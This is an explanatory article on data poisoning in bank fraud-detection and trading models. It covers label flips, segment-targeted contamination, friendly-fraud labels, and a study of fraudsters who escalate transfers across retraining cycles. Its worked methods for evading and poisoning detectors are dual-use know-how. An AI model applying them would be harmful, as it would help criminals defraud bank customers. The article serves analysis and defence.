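# Data poisoning in fraud detection and trading models

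## How fraud and trading models learn, and what poisoning means

Data poisoning is the deliberate corruption of the data a firm uses to train or retrain a machine-learning model. Banks and payment companies use such models to detect fraudulent payments, and trading firms use them to predict prices. In both businesses, much of the training data comes from outside the firm, including from customers, merchants, data vendors, other traders and sometimes the criminals the bank wants to stop. Someone who can change part of that data can change how the model later behaves without having access to the model itself.

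### One card payment

The Fraud Detection Handbook's *Credit card fraud detection system* describes five layers of control for card payments. The terminal checks such things as the PIN, the balance and the spending limit, and hand-written rules block the crudest fraud attempts, all within milliseconds. The remaining layers are scoring rules, which investigators also write by hand, a statistical model, and finally the investigators themselves. Poisoning targets the statistical model because it is the only layer that learns from training data.

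Before a payment reaches the model, software turns it into a row of numbers called features. Many of these summarise the customer's history, such as average spending, the number of purchases that day, and the locations of earlier purchases. The card-fraud model in *Decomposing Global AUC into Cluster-Level Contributions for Localized Model Diagnostics* (2025) uses fourteen features, including the age of the account, whether the card was physically present, and two past fraud rates, one for the merchant and one for its wider category. Those two rates come from old fraud labels, so a wrong label can do harm both as the answer the model learns and as part of a feature.

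The model uses the row to compute a fraud score, which banks usually read as a probability. If the score is above a threshold, the bank blocks the payment or sends it for review. Otherwise, the payment goes through. In the system the Handbook describes, the model runs just after authorisation, and a high score can lead the bank to block the card. Other systems act earlier. PayPal's system automatically blocks high-risk payments and sends suspicious ones to human reviewers, according to *Advanced fraud detection using machine learning models* (2025).

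Then the bank waits to find out whether the score was right. For the few payments that raised an alert, an investigator calls the cardholder and records "genuine" or "fraudulent". For the rest, the bank depends on the customer to notice and report a strange charge, often through a chargeback (a card payment reversed after the cardholder disputes it). *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (2026) puts this delay at days or weeks for card fraud. A payment that nobody disputes normally enters the records as legitimate.

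Each payment, with its label, becomes one row of training data, and the bank periodically retrains the model on the newer rows. It does this because customers and fraudsters change their habits, which statisticians call concept drift, and an old model goes out of date. *SR-Fraud* (Tan, Ma and Zhang, 2026) replayed nine weeks of production payments at the cryptocurrency company Coinbase. A periodically retrained model caught 4.1 percentage points more of the fraud than the same kind of model that was not retrained. But each retraining also adds new rows that outsiders helped to write.

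### Counting the mistakes

An invented bank, the example bank, makes the basic measures concrete. It handles 10 million transactions per period, of which 0.1% are fraud, and it blocks any payment with a score above 5%. Suppose its model performs like this:

| | Bank blocks | Bank approves | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud | 8,000 | 2,000 | 10,000 |
| Legitimate | 49,950 | 9,940,050 | 9,990,000 |
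| Total | 57,950 | 9,942,050 | 10,000,000 |

The definitions follow the Fraud Detection Handbook's *Threshold-based metrics*:

- A **false positive** is a legitimate payment that the model flags or blocks. There are 49,950 here, which gives a false positive rate of 0.5% of legitimate payments.
- A **missed fraud**, or false negative, is a fraud that the model lets through. There are 2,000.
- **Recall** is the share of frauds that the model catches: 8,000 of 10,000, or 80%.
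- **Precision** is the share of flagged payments that really are fraud: 8,000 of 57,950, or about 14%.
- **Fraud prevalence** is the share of all payments that are fraud, here 0.1%.

A lower threshold would raise recall and block more honest customers; a higher one would do the reverse.

Real fraud rates can be even lower. For cards issued in the European Economic Area, the EBA and ECB's *2025 Report on Payment Fraud* (2025) gives a 2024 fraud rate of about 0.015% by number of payments and 0.033% by value. Research datasets often contain far more fraud. Fraud made up 5.04% of the Coinbase sample because Tan and colleagues kept every confirmed fraud but only some of the legitimate payments. Precision depends heavily on how common fraud is, so results from such enriched data may not hold at a bank.

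### One trading model

A price-based trading model learns from a similar table. Each row holds a window of past prices, such as the last thirty days, and a label, buy or sell, that depends on how the price moved next. Sliding the window forward produces another row. *When AI Meets Wall Street* (Zeng, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), a survey of attacks on financial AI, describes one such forecaster, a small neural network that Gallagher and colleagues trained on rolling windows of public stock prices and futures returns.

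Before risking money, the firm backtests the model by applying it to historical prices and calculating what the trades would have earned. *A Word is Worth A Thousand Dollars* (2022) uses a very simple trading rule, which buys every stock the model predicts will rise the next day, splits the money evenly among them, sells them a day later at whatever the price is, and repeats. With $12,000 in the portfolio and ten stocks predicted to rise, $1,200 goes into each. Real strategies also account for trading costs and position limits, but they follow the same logic. If the backtest looks good, the firm uses the model's predictions to place live orders and retrains the model as new prices come in.

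The two pipelines differ most in their labels. A fraud label requires a person to notice something and report it, while a trading label is computed from later prices, so a one-day forecast can be labeled a day later. Trading labels therefore don't depend on anyone's report, but they come from the same price series as the features. A corrupted price can spoil both, as well as the backtest if the firm runs it on the same history.

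### What counts as poisoning

*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy from the US standards institute NIST, provides the standard vocabulary. In a data poisoning attack, an adversary controls part of the training data and adds or changes rows.

The simplest form of poisoning is the label flip, in which the attacker changes a row's recorded outcome, such as fraud to legitimate or buy to sell, and nothing else in the row. *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* (2025) defines it the same way. In a backdoor attack, the attacker plants a pattern in the training data, perhaps an odd combination of amount and merchant type, and the model errs only when that pattern appears again. The attacker therefore has to influence the live payment as well as the training set. *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning* (2026) notes that researchers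 generally use label flips to study a broad loss of performance, whereas a backdoored model may keep its high accuracy on clean data.

The contamination rate is the share of all training rows that are corrupt, whether by intent or by accident. (Papers on attacks tend to write "poisoning rate".) Its role is easiest to see in the formula for training. Let $x_i$ be the features of row $i$, $y_i$ its label, and $f_\theta$ a model with adjustable parameters $\theta$. Training looks for the $\theta$ that minimises the average penalty for wrong answers,

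$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell\big(f_\theta(x_i), y_i\big).$$

If a share $\varepsilon$ of the rows is corrupt, this average splits into

$$(1-\varepsilon)\,L_{\text{good}}(\theta) + \varepsilon\,L_{\text{bad}}(\theta),$$

where each $L$ is the average penalty over one group of rows. Ordinary training has no way to tell the groups apart. A small $\varepsilon$ can still matter if the bad rows all pull in the same direction in a region where there are few good rows to oppose them. The choice of denominator matters too. If someone at the example bank relabels 1,000 frauds as legitimate, the contamination rate is 0.01%, yet one fraud in ten now carries the wrong label.

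To poison a fraud model, a criminal group might make payments that resemble the frauds it has planned and leave them undisputed, so that the bank labels them as legitimate. After the bank next retrains the model, the model would slightly underestimate the risk of similar payments.

Evasion changes the input but leaves the model unchanged. *Adversarial Learning in Real-World Fraud Detection* (Lunghi, Simitsis and colleagues, 2023) describes a brute-force form. A fraudster compromises a number of cards and tries out transactions to learn which ones pass, losing some cards in the process, then designs the real frauds to resemble those that passed.

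Innocent errors can put the same wrong rows in the data as an attack. *On some studies of Fraud Detection Pipeline and related issues* (2022) gives the example of customers who rarely check their card statements. Fraud they don't report stays in the data as genuine purchases.

An attacker can tamper with a model's parameters directly, without touching the training data. NIST calls this model poisoning and finds it mostly in software supply chains and federated learning. In a federated fraud scheme, several banks build a shared model without pooling customer records. Each bank trains on its own data and sends only numerical updates to a central server. A dishonest bank can send a doctored update, and Zeng and colleagues stress that privacy rules prevent the server from inspecting the data that supposedly produced it.

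Evasion and poisoning are harder to separate in practice than in theory. A fraud that gets past the model today and that no customer reports becomes a mislabelled row in next month's training data. That row counts towards the contamination rate even if the fraudster had no interest in influencing future versions of the model.

### Who can touch the training data

Goldblum, Tsipras and colleagues (2020), in *Dataset Security for Machine Learning*, separate outsiders who leave bad data where a firm will collect it from those who can submit it directly. A bank has both kinds, plus its own staff:

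- **Customers** supply the transactions and many of the labels, through disputes and through their answers when an investigator calls.
- **Fraudsters** generate rows whenever they use a stolen card or an account of their own.
- **Merchants** influence the transactions that pass through their shops, and with them any feature based on the merchant's past fraud rate.
- **Data vendors** sell risk information that goes straight into scores. Mastercard's Decision Intelligence, for one, draws on third-party risk feeds.
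- **Analysts**, including fraud investigators, decide which label an alert receives.
- **Other insiders**, such as engineers and contractors, may be able to edit stored records or the code that prepares them.
- **Other banks** in a shared scheme contribute data or model updates that nobody else can fully check.

For trading models, the list also includes everyone else in the market. *Adversarial Attacks on Machine Learning Systems for High-Frequency Trading* (2020) notes that honest and malicious traders receive the same order-book data (the exchange's record of offers to buy and sell), which includes any malicious orders. *Adversarial Attacks on Probabilistic Autoregressive Forecasting Models* (2020) considers a trader who moves a price just by buying and then selling. Both papers study evasion, but a firm that stores those prices will later train on them. *A Convex-Analytic Reformulation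 for Poisoning Attacks on Logistic Regression* (2026) lists predicting the direction of the S&P 500 among the realistic targets for poisoning, alongside spam filtering. Moving the S&P 500 costs far more than sending spam, so an attacker would more plausibly target a thinly traded stock or the firm's stored copy of the data.

Lunghi and colleagues doubt that an outsider could achieve much against a large bank. Banks generally don't publish their training sets, and production systems process so many transactions that even many fraudsters working in parallel would struggle to inject enough to matter. This argument about volume is strong for an outsider who wants to shift the whole model, but much weaker for an employee who can edit labels in bulk or a vendor whose feed supplies a feature for every row.

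### Two directions of harm

Corrupt training data can make a fraud model too strict or too lenient. If legitimate payments are labeled as fraud, the model gives similar payments higher fraud scores, and the bank turns away more honest customers. Labeling frauds as legitimate lowers the scores of similar payments, so more fraud goes through. Zeng and colleagues describe both illicit transfers that go unnoticed and compliance teams overwhelmed by false alarms. Security researchers call an attack that floods a system with false positives an availability attack, and one that exploits missed frauds an integrity attack.

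A thief usually wants the model to miss fraud, because the thief makes money from payments the bank approves and gains nothing when it blocks other people's payments. A wave of false positives is also easier to notice, because honest customers complain when their cards stop working, whereas nobody complains about a missed fraud until a victim reads a statement. The attacker only needs the model to be wrong about the payments they intend to make, even if it doesn't get worse in general.

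A saboteur or an extortionist, however, might want false positives for their own sake. False positives can also help hide real fraud, since investigators can check only a few alerts a day, and the Fraud Detection Handbook warns that they might ignore further alerts when too many prove false. Accidents can also cause the error least useful to a thief, as when a bank loads a faulty chargeback file that marks thousands of honest payments as fraud.

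## How a few wrong fraud labels raise false positives

Fraud is so rare that a model learns to recognise it from a tiny part of its training data. At the example bank, fraud makes up 10,000 of 10 million rows. If a few thousand legitimate purchases are mislabelled as fraud, they substantially change the set of fraud examples while barely reducing the 9.99 million legitimate rows.

### How much of the fraud class is false

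Suppose someone relabels legitimate payments as fraud, or a faulty process does it by accident. Let $\varepsilon$ be the contamination rate, counting only these rows, and let $p$ be the true fraud prevalence. The rows labelled fraud now consist of real frauds, which are a share $p$ of all payments, and false ones, which are a share $\varepsilon$. The false part of the fraud class is therefore

$$\frac{\varepsilon}{\varepsilon + p}.$$

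With 0.1% contamination and 0.1% prevalence, this comes to one half. The example bank would have 10,000 real frauds and 10,000 ordinary purchases under the same label. Other combinations give these false shares:

| Contamination rate | 0.015% fraud | 0.1% fraud | 1% fraud | 5% fraud |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 40% | 9% | 1% | 0.2% |
| 0.1% | 87% | 50% | 9% | 2% |
| 1% | 99% | 91% | 50% | 17% |

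The 0.015% column matches the fraud rate that the EBA and ECB report for European cards, and the 5% column is close to the rate in the enriched Coinbase sample. The same contamination rate corrupts a much larger share of the fraud class at a real bank than in an enriched research dataset, so an experiment on enriched data can overstate how robust a fraud model would be in use.

Even so, half the fraud class can be false without the bank blocking many more customers. It depends on where the false frauds are. Suppose the errors hit legitimate payments at random, a share $r$ of them. A type of payment whose true fraud probability is $q$ will then appear in the training data with a fraud probability of

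$$q' = q + r(1-q).$$

If $r$ is 0.1%, an accurate model raises every score by at most 0.1 percentage points. The example bank blocks at 5%, so it would newly block only the payments that used to score between about 4.9% and 5%.

Scattered errors can do more harm if the bank trains on equal numbers of fraud and legitimate rows, a common remedy when one class is rare. In the half-false case, the bank would train on 20,000 rows labelled as fraud and a sample of 20,000 legitimate rows. Since 10,000 of the fraud labels are on ordinary purchases, a type of payment with no real fraud would be labelled as fraud in one row out of three, and its raw score would be about 33%. Converting raw scores back into real-world probabilities removes most of this inflation. But if the bank instead declines payments above a fixed raw score, such as 30%, it would decline every payment it received.

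### When the errors fall in one segment

Now suppose all the wrong labels fall in a single segment that holds a share $m$ of the bank's traffic. The segment's observed fraud rate rises by

$$\frac{\varepsilon}{m}.$$

A small segment makes $m$ small, so even a tiny contamination rate can produce a large rise.

Suppose one segment of the example bank's traffic, perhaps payments to online ticket sellers in one region, has 20,000 payments, or 0.2% of the total. At the bank's average rate, 20 of them are frauds. Someone then relabels 1,000 of the legitimate payments, or 0.01% of the bank's training rows, as fraud. The segment now appears to have 1,020 frauds, which raises its observed fraud rate from 0.1% to 5.1%, just above the blocking threshold. If the model scores all payments in the segment alike, the bank will block the whole segment after the next retraining.

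If traffic stays the same in the next period, the bank declines 19,980 legitimate payments in this segment instead of the usual 100 or so, and catches perhaps four more frauds. Each wrongly declined payment is a potential lost sale. The bank's total false positives rise from 49,950 to about 69,800, and its overall false positive rate rises from 0.5% to 0.7%, which might look like ordinary variation.

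If the same 1,000 wrong labels had been spread evenly over all payments, about two would have landed in this segment. All scores would have risen by about 0.01 percentage points, and almost nobody would have noticed a difference at the checkout.

The number of rows needed to block a whole segment is the segment's size multiplied by the gap between the threshold and the segment's true fraud rate. Here that is 20,000 × (5% − 0.1%), or 980 rows, so 1,000 is just enough. With 500, the segment's observed fraud rate would be 2.6%, and the bank wouldn't block all of it. But scores in the segment would still rise by about 2.5 percentage points, so the bank would decline payments that used to score above roughly 2.6%.

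This assumes that the model can isolate the segment. A decision tree often can, because it splits the training rows by successive features, such as merchant type and then region, and scores each final group by the share of frauds in it. If one of the final groups matches the poisoned segment, its score reflects the full 5.1%. But if the model has no feature for region, the smallest group it can form might be ten times as large. The same 1,000 labels would then raise the observed fraud rate of 200,000 payments by only half a percentage point, to 0.6%, and few of those payments would cross the threshold.

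A plain logistic regression adds up a separate contribution from each feature. Unless it includes a term for the combination of merchant type and region, the wrong fraud labels raise scores a little for ticket sellers everywhere and for every merchant in the region. The damage then affects more merchants but is much smaller for each one.

This condition need not hold if one of the model's features is the merchant's past fraud rate. Wrong fraud labels at one merchant raise that rate as soon as the bank updates it, so even a simple model that has not been retrained will give the merchant's customers higher risk scores.

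An insider could place the errors this precisely. *Approaching the Harm of Gradient Attacks While Only Flipping Labels* (2025) gives as one realistic case an employee of a data provider who can edit labels but not features.

### Experiments with scattered and concentrated errors

In *Subpopulation Data Poisoning Attacks* (2020), Jagielski, Severi and colleagues tested concentrated label errors on UCI Adult, a dataset of 48,843 people. They trained a small neural network to predict from demographic data whether someone earns more than $50,000 a year. To poison the training set, they sorted the records into 100 clusters of similar people, took extra records from one cluster, gave them the wrong label and added them to the set. They then measured how much the error rate rose on new records inside and outside that cluster.

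The error rate rose by 66.7 percentage points in the worst-hit cluster and by an average of 36.7 points across the five worst-hit clusters. Outside the targeted clusters, it rose by an average of 1.4 points, though that figure comes from runs with half as many added rows.

This took very few rows for a dataset of this size, though the exact number is unclear. The paper's text reports 48 added rows for the worst cluster, but its results table lists 48 as the cluster's size. This version of the attack added two rows per member, so the number should be about 96.

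The 66.7-point figure is the worst result among 100 clusters, so it should not be taken as typical. Clusters this small also have few test records, so a handful of people can change the result substantially. When Jagielski and colleagues instead grouped people by education, race and gender, the damage to the worst group fell from 46.7 to 25 points when they doubled the number of added rows, which they attributed to quirks of neural network training. Some groups also resisted the attack, and no group's accuracy fell to zero.

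In the paper, the attack works under the same condition as at the example bank. The attacker has to pick a group that the model can separate from the rest of the data, or the errors spread beyond that group. Larger models were generally easier to attack than smaller ones, possibly because they learn more rules that apply only to particular groups.

Jagielski and colleagues also prove that a learner which decides group by group is inherently vulnerable to this attack. With high probability, the attacker needs to add fewer than twice as many wrong rows as the smallest group is expected to contain. The proof covers models that choose the more likely label, so the wrong labels must outnumber the right ones. Causing false positives is much easier if a bank blocks transactions at a 5% estimated chance of fraud. One fraud label for every nineteen legitimate ones is then enough, which is why 1,000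 wrong rows can get a whole segment of 20,000 blocked.

Random label errors do much less damage. *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning* compares three kinds of model on two sets of small images, one of handwritten digits and one of clothing. Each model learned from 8,000 images, with 5%, 10% or 20% of the labels changed at random. A random forest, which averages the votes of many decision trees, lost at most 0.75 points of accuracy. The other two models, which add up the contributions of each feature, lost more. Logistic regression lost between 1.9 and 7.1 points, and a linear support vector machine lost between 2.8 and 6.6.

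A likely reason the forest lost less than the linear models is that a wrong label affects only some of its trees, and correctly labelled neighbours outvote it. That gap is large enough to take seriously, but the forest's own losses are too small to interpret, since each result comes from a single run on 2,000 test images, and on the clothing images the forest lost less at 20% contamination than at 5%.

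But these images come in ten equally common classes, so they are a poor guide to fraud. If someone flipped a random 5% of all labels at the example bank, about 500,000 legitimate payments would be labeled as fraud, alongside 9,500 real frauds. Every type of payment would then have an observed fraud rate of at least 5%, and a model that learned those rates accurately would make the bank block nearly every payment. A forest that stays accurate with 5% random errors in balanced images, where it only has to pick the most likely class, might fail when fraud is rare and the blocking threshold is low.

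The choice of rows matters too. In *Label Sanitization against Label Flipping Poisoning Attacks*, Paudice, Muñoz-González and Lupu (2018) tested an attacker that had full knowledge of the model and the data and chose the most damaging labels to flip, one at a time. Flipping 20% of the labels multiplied a linear classifier's error by 2.8 to 6.0, depending on the dataset. In the image comparison, flipping a random 20% multiplied the error of the two linear models by only 1.3 to 1.7. This comparison is rough because the datasets differ and Paudice and colleagues trained on just 100 rows, but the gap is what one would expect if the choice of rows matters a great deal.

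An overall score can fail to show both kinds of error. *Identifying Suspected Mislabeled Apps in Google Play Application Removal Prediction* (2026) reports 7,598 suspected wrong labels among 870,514 apps, a little under 1%. Correcting or removing them didn't improve the model's AUC, the probability that it ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. These labels were only suspected to be wrong, and the test data probably had errors too. Still, so few rows could barely have changed an average over 261,155 test apps.

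*Poisoned Acoustics* (2026) shows that a few wrong labels can make a model fail on a rare class while its overall accuracy stays steady. The model identifies vehicles by sound, and about 3% of the recordings are trucks. Relabelling 48 truck recordings as cars (0.5% of the training data) made it mistake about 96% of trucks for cars, while its overall accuracy stayed at 87.6%. This relabelled the rare class as the common one, so it is closer to hiding fraud than to causing false alarms. But the paper's explanation applies in both directions. Errors within a group that makes up a share $\beta$ of the data can't lower overall accuracy by more than $\beta$. For the example bank's blocked segment, the limit is 0.2 percentage points.

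### Experiments on fraud data

Few experiments use fraud data, and those that do often corrupt a large share of the labels. *Benchmarking noisy label detection methods* (2025), a comparison of tools for finding wrong labels, flips 20% of the labels in its credit-fraud dataset. That may be a fair test for a cleaning tool, but it is weak evidence of what happens at a bank where one label in ten thousand is wrong.

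*GFLC* (2025) is closer to real conditions. It uses the Bank Account Fraud dataset of applications to open an account, about 1.15% of which are fraudulent. The paper cites an earlier experiment on label errors in which flipping only legitimate labels led to much the same conclusions as flipping labels of both kinds. This may be because, when the same share of each class is flipped, about 86 legitimate applications are mislabeled as fraud for every fraud mislabeled as legitimate. *GFLC* aimed to make models fairer, though, and did not measure the effect on false positives at a fixed blocking threshold.

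Kure, Sarkar and colleagues (2025) trained a random forest to detect fraud in a dataset of one million insurance claims, flipped 5% of the labels, and trained it again. In *Detecting and Preventing Data Poisoning Attacks on AI Models*, they report that the false positive rate rose from 0.5% to 2.8%, while recall fell from 88% to 47%. By these figures, the poisoned model flagged more honest claims and missed more than half of the fraud.

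The figures don't fit together, however. Precision depends on recall, the false positive rate and how common fraud is, so anyone who knows the first three can work out the fourth:

$$\frac{p}{1-p} = \frac{\text{precision} \times \text{false positive rate}}{\text{recall} \times (1 - \text{precision})}.$$

Accuracy, the share of all claims that the model classifies correctly, gives a second way to calculate the same thing:

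$$p = \frac{1 - \text{false positive rate} - \text{accuracy}}{1 - \text{false positive rate} - \text{recall}}.$$

Both formulas should give the same prevalence for the same test set. They don't:

| | Clean model | Poisoned model |
|---|---|---|
| False positive rate | 0.5% | 2.8% |
| Recall | 88% | 47% |
| Precision | 79% | 38% |
| Accuracy | 97.2% | 74.5% |
| Fraud prevalence implied by precision | 2.1% | 3.5% |
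| Fraud prevalence implied by accuracy | 20% | 45% |

A single test set cannot have fraud rates of 2%, 20% and 45% at once. The margins of error that Kure and colleagues give are far too small to explain the differences. Flipping labels in the test set by mistake would not explain them either, since that would raise a true fraud rate of 2.1% only to about 7%. If fraud was as rare as the precision figures imply, the accuracy should have been about 99% before the attack and 95% after it.

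Kure and colleagues also don't make clear which labels they flipped. One passage says 5% of "fraud and non-fraud labels", and another says 5% of "fraud labels". With 2.1% fraud, the first would change 50,000 rows, and about 70% of the rows labeled fraud would then be legitimate. The second would change only about 1,000 rows, all from fraud to legitimate. That should make the model more lenient, which is hard to reconcile with a jump in false positives. The paper also mentions that the flips significantly changed the class balance, which fits the first description better.

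The experiment gives weak support for the direction of the effect and almost none for its size. Flipping labels in both classes could well both raise false positives and lower recall, because it makes the classes harder to tell apart. But 0.5% to 2.8% is not a usable estimate of how 5% contamination would affect a bank.

### Wrong fraud labels without an attacker

Some fraud research assumes that fraud labels are never wrong. *Fraud Detection via Bayesian Positive-Unlabeled Learning with Gaussian Processes and Multilayer Networks* (2026), for instance, treats every confirmed fraud as real and allows only for frauds that go unlabeled because an audit missed them or never took place. That may be reasonable if an auditor has confirmed each case, but in card payments the fraud label is often based on the customer's claim.

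Customers sometimes dispute payments that they made themselves. The industry calls this first-party misuse or friendly fraud, though it isn't always dishonest. Visa gives several ordinary causes, such as a relative using a saved card or the cardholder not recognising the merchant's name on the statement. If the bank records the dispute as fraud, the training data will include a normal purchase by the real cardholder labelled as fraud.

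Visa puts first-party misuse at about 20% of fraudulent disputes worldwide, and at up to 30% for high-volume online merchants. In the survey behind Visa's *2026 Global eCommerce Payments & Fraud Report* (2026), merchants attributed 17% of fraudulent disputes to first-party misuse, down from 20% a year earlier. Merchants in North America put the share at 21%.

Mattei and van Wezel (2025), in *When Customers Become Fraudsters*, asked 18 financial institutions to break down their chargebacks. On average, 14% were first-party fraud, 57% were fraud by someone else, and the rest did not involve fraud. About a fifth of the fraud chargebacks were therefore for genuine purchases.

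All of these are estimates by businesses that handle disputes, no one checked the individual cases, and the results depend heavily on who counts and what they count. In Chargebacks911's *2026 Chargeback Field Report* (2026), merchants attribute 43.8% of their chargeback losses to friendly fraud, while the share is 86% in the company's own data. Chargebacks911 sells services for fighting chargebacks, so it has an interest in a high number. Its figures also cover all chargebacks, including complaints about faulty goods, so they can't be compared directly with Visa's 20%.

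Honest mistakes seem to be about as common as deliberate abuse. Mattei and van Wezel report a survey that asked consumers whether they had ever disputed a payment that they or a relative had made. In the United States, 12% said they had done so by mistake, and 11% said they had done so because they couldn't pay or didn't want to. The figures were 8% and 9% in the United Kingdom, and 15% and 16% in Singapore. These are shares of people, not of disputes, and some respondents may have described deliberate abuse as a mistake.

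If a fifth of the example bank's fraud labels were false in this way, 2,500 genuine purchases would be labeled as fraud alongside its 10,000 real frauds. Those purchases would make up 0.025% of all rows, two and a half times the share in the targeted attack. If they were spread evenly, they would raise the average score by only 0.025 percentage points.

Wrong fraud labels probably aren't spread evenly. Visa finds friendly fraud especially common in digital goods, subscriptions and expensive travel. Suppose 1% of the genuine payments in one subscription segment end in a fraud dispute because customers forgot about a renewal. The segment's observed fraud rate would rise from 0.1% to about 1.1%, and the bank would start blocking payments there that used to score just above 4%. For the bank to block every payment in the segment, the share of genuine payments disputed as fraud would have to be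 nearly 5%. That seems unlikely in normal times, but it could happen at a single merchant that changes the name on its bills and confuses hundreds of customers at once.

These labels are wrong for a model that is supposed to recognise stolen cards, but a bank that wants to predict costly disputes, whatever their cause, has a reason to keep them. Problems arise when the bank uses one label for both purposes.

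Banks have little incentive to sort them out. According to Escalent's *Chargebacks* (2026), a white paper sponsored by Mastercard, nine in ten disputes end in the customer's favour. Customers go straight to the bank in three-quarters of cases, so the merchant has no chance to explain the charge first. A refund also keeps the customer loyal, with 67% of card issuers seeing customers use their cards more after winning a fraud dispute. One in five institutions doesn't track how many payments each customer disputes, most often because it doesn't want to inconvenience customers.

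Banks sometimes refund a disputed purchase even when the merchant has good evidence that the customer made it. Visa lets merchants show, for example, that the purchase came from the same device as earlier purchases that the customer never questioned. Eleven institutions told Mattei and van Wezel that, when given such evidence, they held the cardholder liable in 64% of cases on average and refunded the money in the other 36%. A bank that refunds a customer to avoid a conflict can still correct the fraud label in its training data, but someone has to remember to do it.

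Investigators also make mistakes. According to *AMLgentex* (2025), which simulates data for money laundering research, rule-based systems send investigators so many false alarms that they may flag a transaction simply out of caution, and it then enters the training data as suspicious. Even a report to the authorities doesn't prove that a crime took place. The simulation imitates such errors by flipping labels at random, which may understate the problem, since tired or cautious investigators are likely to make the same mistake about the same sort of customer. A model that learns from those mistakes will raise more alarms about that sort of customer, adding to the false alarms that made investigators cautious. Measured error rates are scarce, so it is hard to say how often real investigators get it wrong.

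Shared blocklists can spread one firm's mistake to many others. In the UK, financial firms record suspected fraudsters in a database called Cifas, where other members can see the entry, known as a marker. According to one decision by the Financial Ombudsman Service, which settles complaints against financial firms, a firm is supposed to have strong enough evidence to report the person to the police with confidence, and it shouldn't record a marker against someone who acted unwittingly.

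Firms don't always meet that standard. In one case before the Financial Ombudsman Service, the lender Zopa turned down an applicant because it believed he had supplied altered documents, and recorded a marker against him. Zopa later accepted that it should never have recorded the marker and offered him £250. In another case, the ombudsman concluded that a marker had affected other firms' risk assessments of a man and was probably why they had refused him accounts.

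These cases show that wrong markers exist and that other firms act on them, but not how common such markers are. A wrong marker can cause a false positive without any retraining if a bank's model uses the marker as a feature. It can also lead to a false fraud label if the bank rejects the customer's application because of the marker and records it as attempted fraud. The customer may not know about the marker, since HM Treasury has no plans to make firms tell people when they record one against them.

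## How fraudsters can shift a bank's model through retraining

Frauds can also enter the training data mislabelled as legitimate payments. A fraudster can cause this without access to the bank's records, by making fraudulent payments that the model doesn't flag and nobody disputes.

### How one accepted fraud can help the next

Suppose a criminal has taken over a customer's online banking, and the bank's model tends to block this customer's transfers to new recipients when they exceed about €2,000. The loop then runs like this:

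1. The criminal sends €1,800 to an accomplice. The model gives the transfer a low score, and the bank lets it through.
2. The customer doesn't notice, so the bank stores the transfer as legitimate.
3. The bank retrains the model, which now has one more example of such a transfer apparently doing no harm.
4. The criminal tries €2,200. If that passes too, it enters the next training set, and the criminal can aim higher again.

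The fraudster only sends payments and never edits a label. Biarese, in *AdvBench*, a master's thesis from Milan (2022–23), counts every successful evasion as poisoning if the bank retrains regularly. By that definition, such a payment counts as poisoning even if it has no measurable effect on the model.

A single row usually has very little effect. When a bank trains a logistic regression, each row $i$ pulls on the model's parameters by

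$$(y_i - p_i)\,x_i,$$

where $x_i$ stands for the row's features, $y_i$ is 1 for fraud and 0 for legitimate, and $p_i$ is the model's current score. Say the €1,800 transfer scores 4%. With the wrong label, it pulls with a strength of 0.04 towards leniency. With the right label, it would have pulled with a strength of 0.96 towards strictness. A payment needs a low score to pass, so the model already nearly agrees with the wrong label and learns little from it. The bank loses more by not having a correct example of fraud.

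The example bank blocks payments that score above 5%, so an accepted payment's pull on the model is at most 0.05. If a bank trains on equal numbers of fraud and legitimate rows and blocks payments with a raw score above 50%, the limit is 0.5.

Even without retraining, an accepted fraud can also make the next one harder to detect. Once the bank adds the €1,800 transfer to the customer's payment history, the customer's average transfer goes up, so a €2,200 transfer looks less unusual to the model.

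### Thirty customers of an Italian bank

In *Fraud Detection Under Siege* (2023), Paladini, Monti and colleagues simulated the full cycle of fraud and retraining. They started with about 471,000 legitimate transfers that customers of an Italian bank made between October 2014 and February 2015. They had only 627 transfers from real fraud cases, so they added about 4,200 artificial ones, bringing frauds to about 1% of the total.

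They trained six detectors on this data: a logistic regression, a linear support vector machine (SVM), a small neural network, a random forest, XGBoost (which builds decision trees one after another, each correcting the errors of those before it) and an active-learning system. The active-learning system combined the random forest with a model that detects unusual payments.

The simulated attacker picked thirty customers at random and stole from them for up to two months, while the bank retrained its model every week or every two weeks. In each round, the attacker studied a victim's past transfers, prepared new ones that fitted the victim's habits, and tested them on its own imitation of the bank's model. The attacker sent only the transfers that the imitation accepted, about one in ten, then waited for the bank to retrain before trying more and larger ones. If the bank's model flagged a transfer,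 the bank protected that customer, but the attack on the others continued.

Paladini and colleagues varied how greedy the attacker was and how much the attacker knew. An attacker with no knowledge of the system had to guess everything about the model. One with partial knowledge knew the model's features and retraining schedule, and one with full knowledge had an exact copy of the model.

Without knowledge of the system, the attacker took between €41,995 and €349,876, depending on the detector and the strategy. Partial knowledge didn't consistently help, though the most the attacker took rose to €388,342. With full knowledge, the attacker took up to €1,029,231 and was never caught, because they could use an exact copy of the detector to check in advance which transfers would pass. With partial or no knowledge, the attacker was caught for between 53% and 91% of the victims, but often only after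 some money had been taken.

These sums came from very few transfers. Across all the attacks on undefended models, the poisoning rate was between about 0.01% and 0.04%, and the attack that took over a million euros needed about 167 transfers. The paper's unit for this rate is easy to misread. For the €349,876 case, it gives 236.75% in a row marked 10⁻⁴, which means 0.0237%, or about 113 of 476,000 transfers. That works out to a plausible €3,100 per transfer. A rate of 2.37% would mean about 11,000 transfers of €31 each, which makes no sense for a thief trying to take as much as possible.

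### Which models lost most

The next table shows the losses averaged over the three strategies, with retraining every two weeks. It also gives each detector's false positive rate on data without the attack.

| Detector | False positive rate | Loss, no knowledge | Loss, partial knowledge | Loss, full knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Active learning | 9.4% | €53,000 | €57,000 | €274,000 |
| Random forest | 7.3% | €55,000 | €81,000 | €294,000 |
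| XGBoost | 5.0% | €187,000 | €158,000 | €424,000 |
| Logistic regression | 4.9% | €256,000 | €316,000 | €673,000 |
| Neural network | 4.6% | €267,000 | €276,000 | €502,000 |
| Linear SVM | 4.4% | €291,000 | €251,000 | €920,000 |

When the fraudster had no inside knowledge, the random forest had the lowest single loss (€41,995) and the SVM had the highest. Paladini and colleagues attribute the larger losses to "shallower" models, including the SVM, the logistic regression and the neural network.

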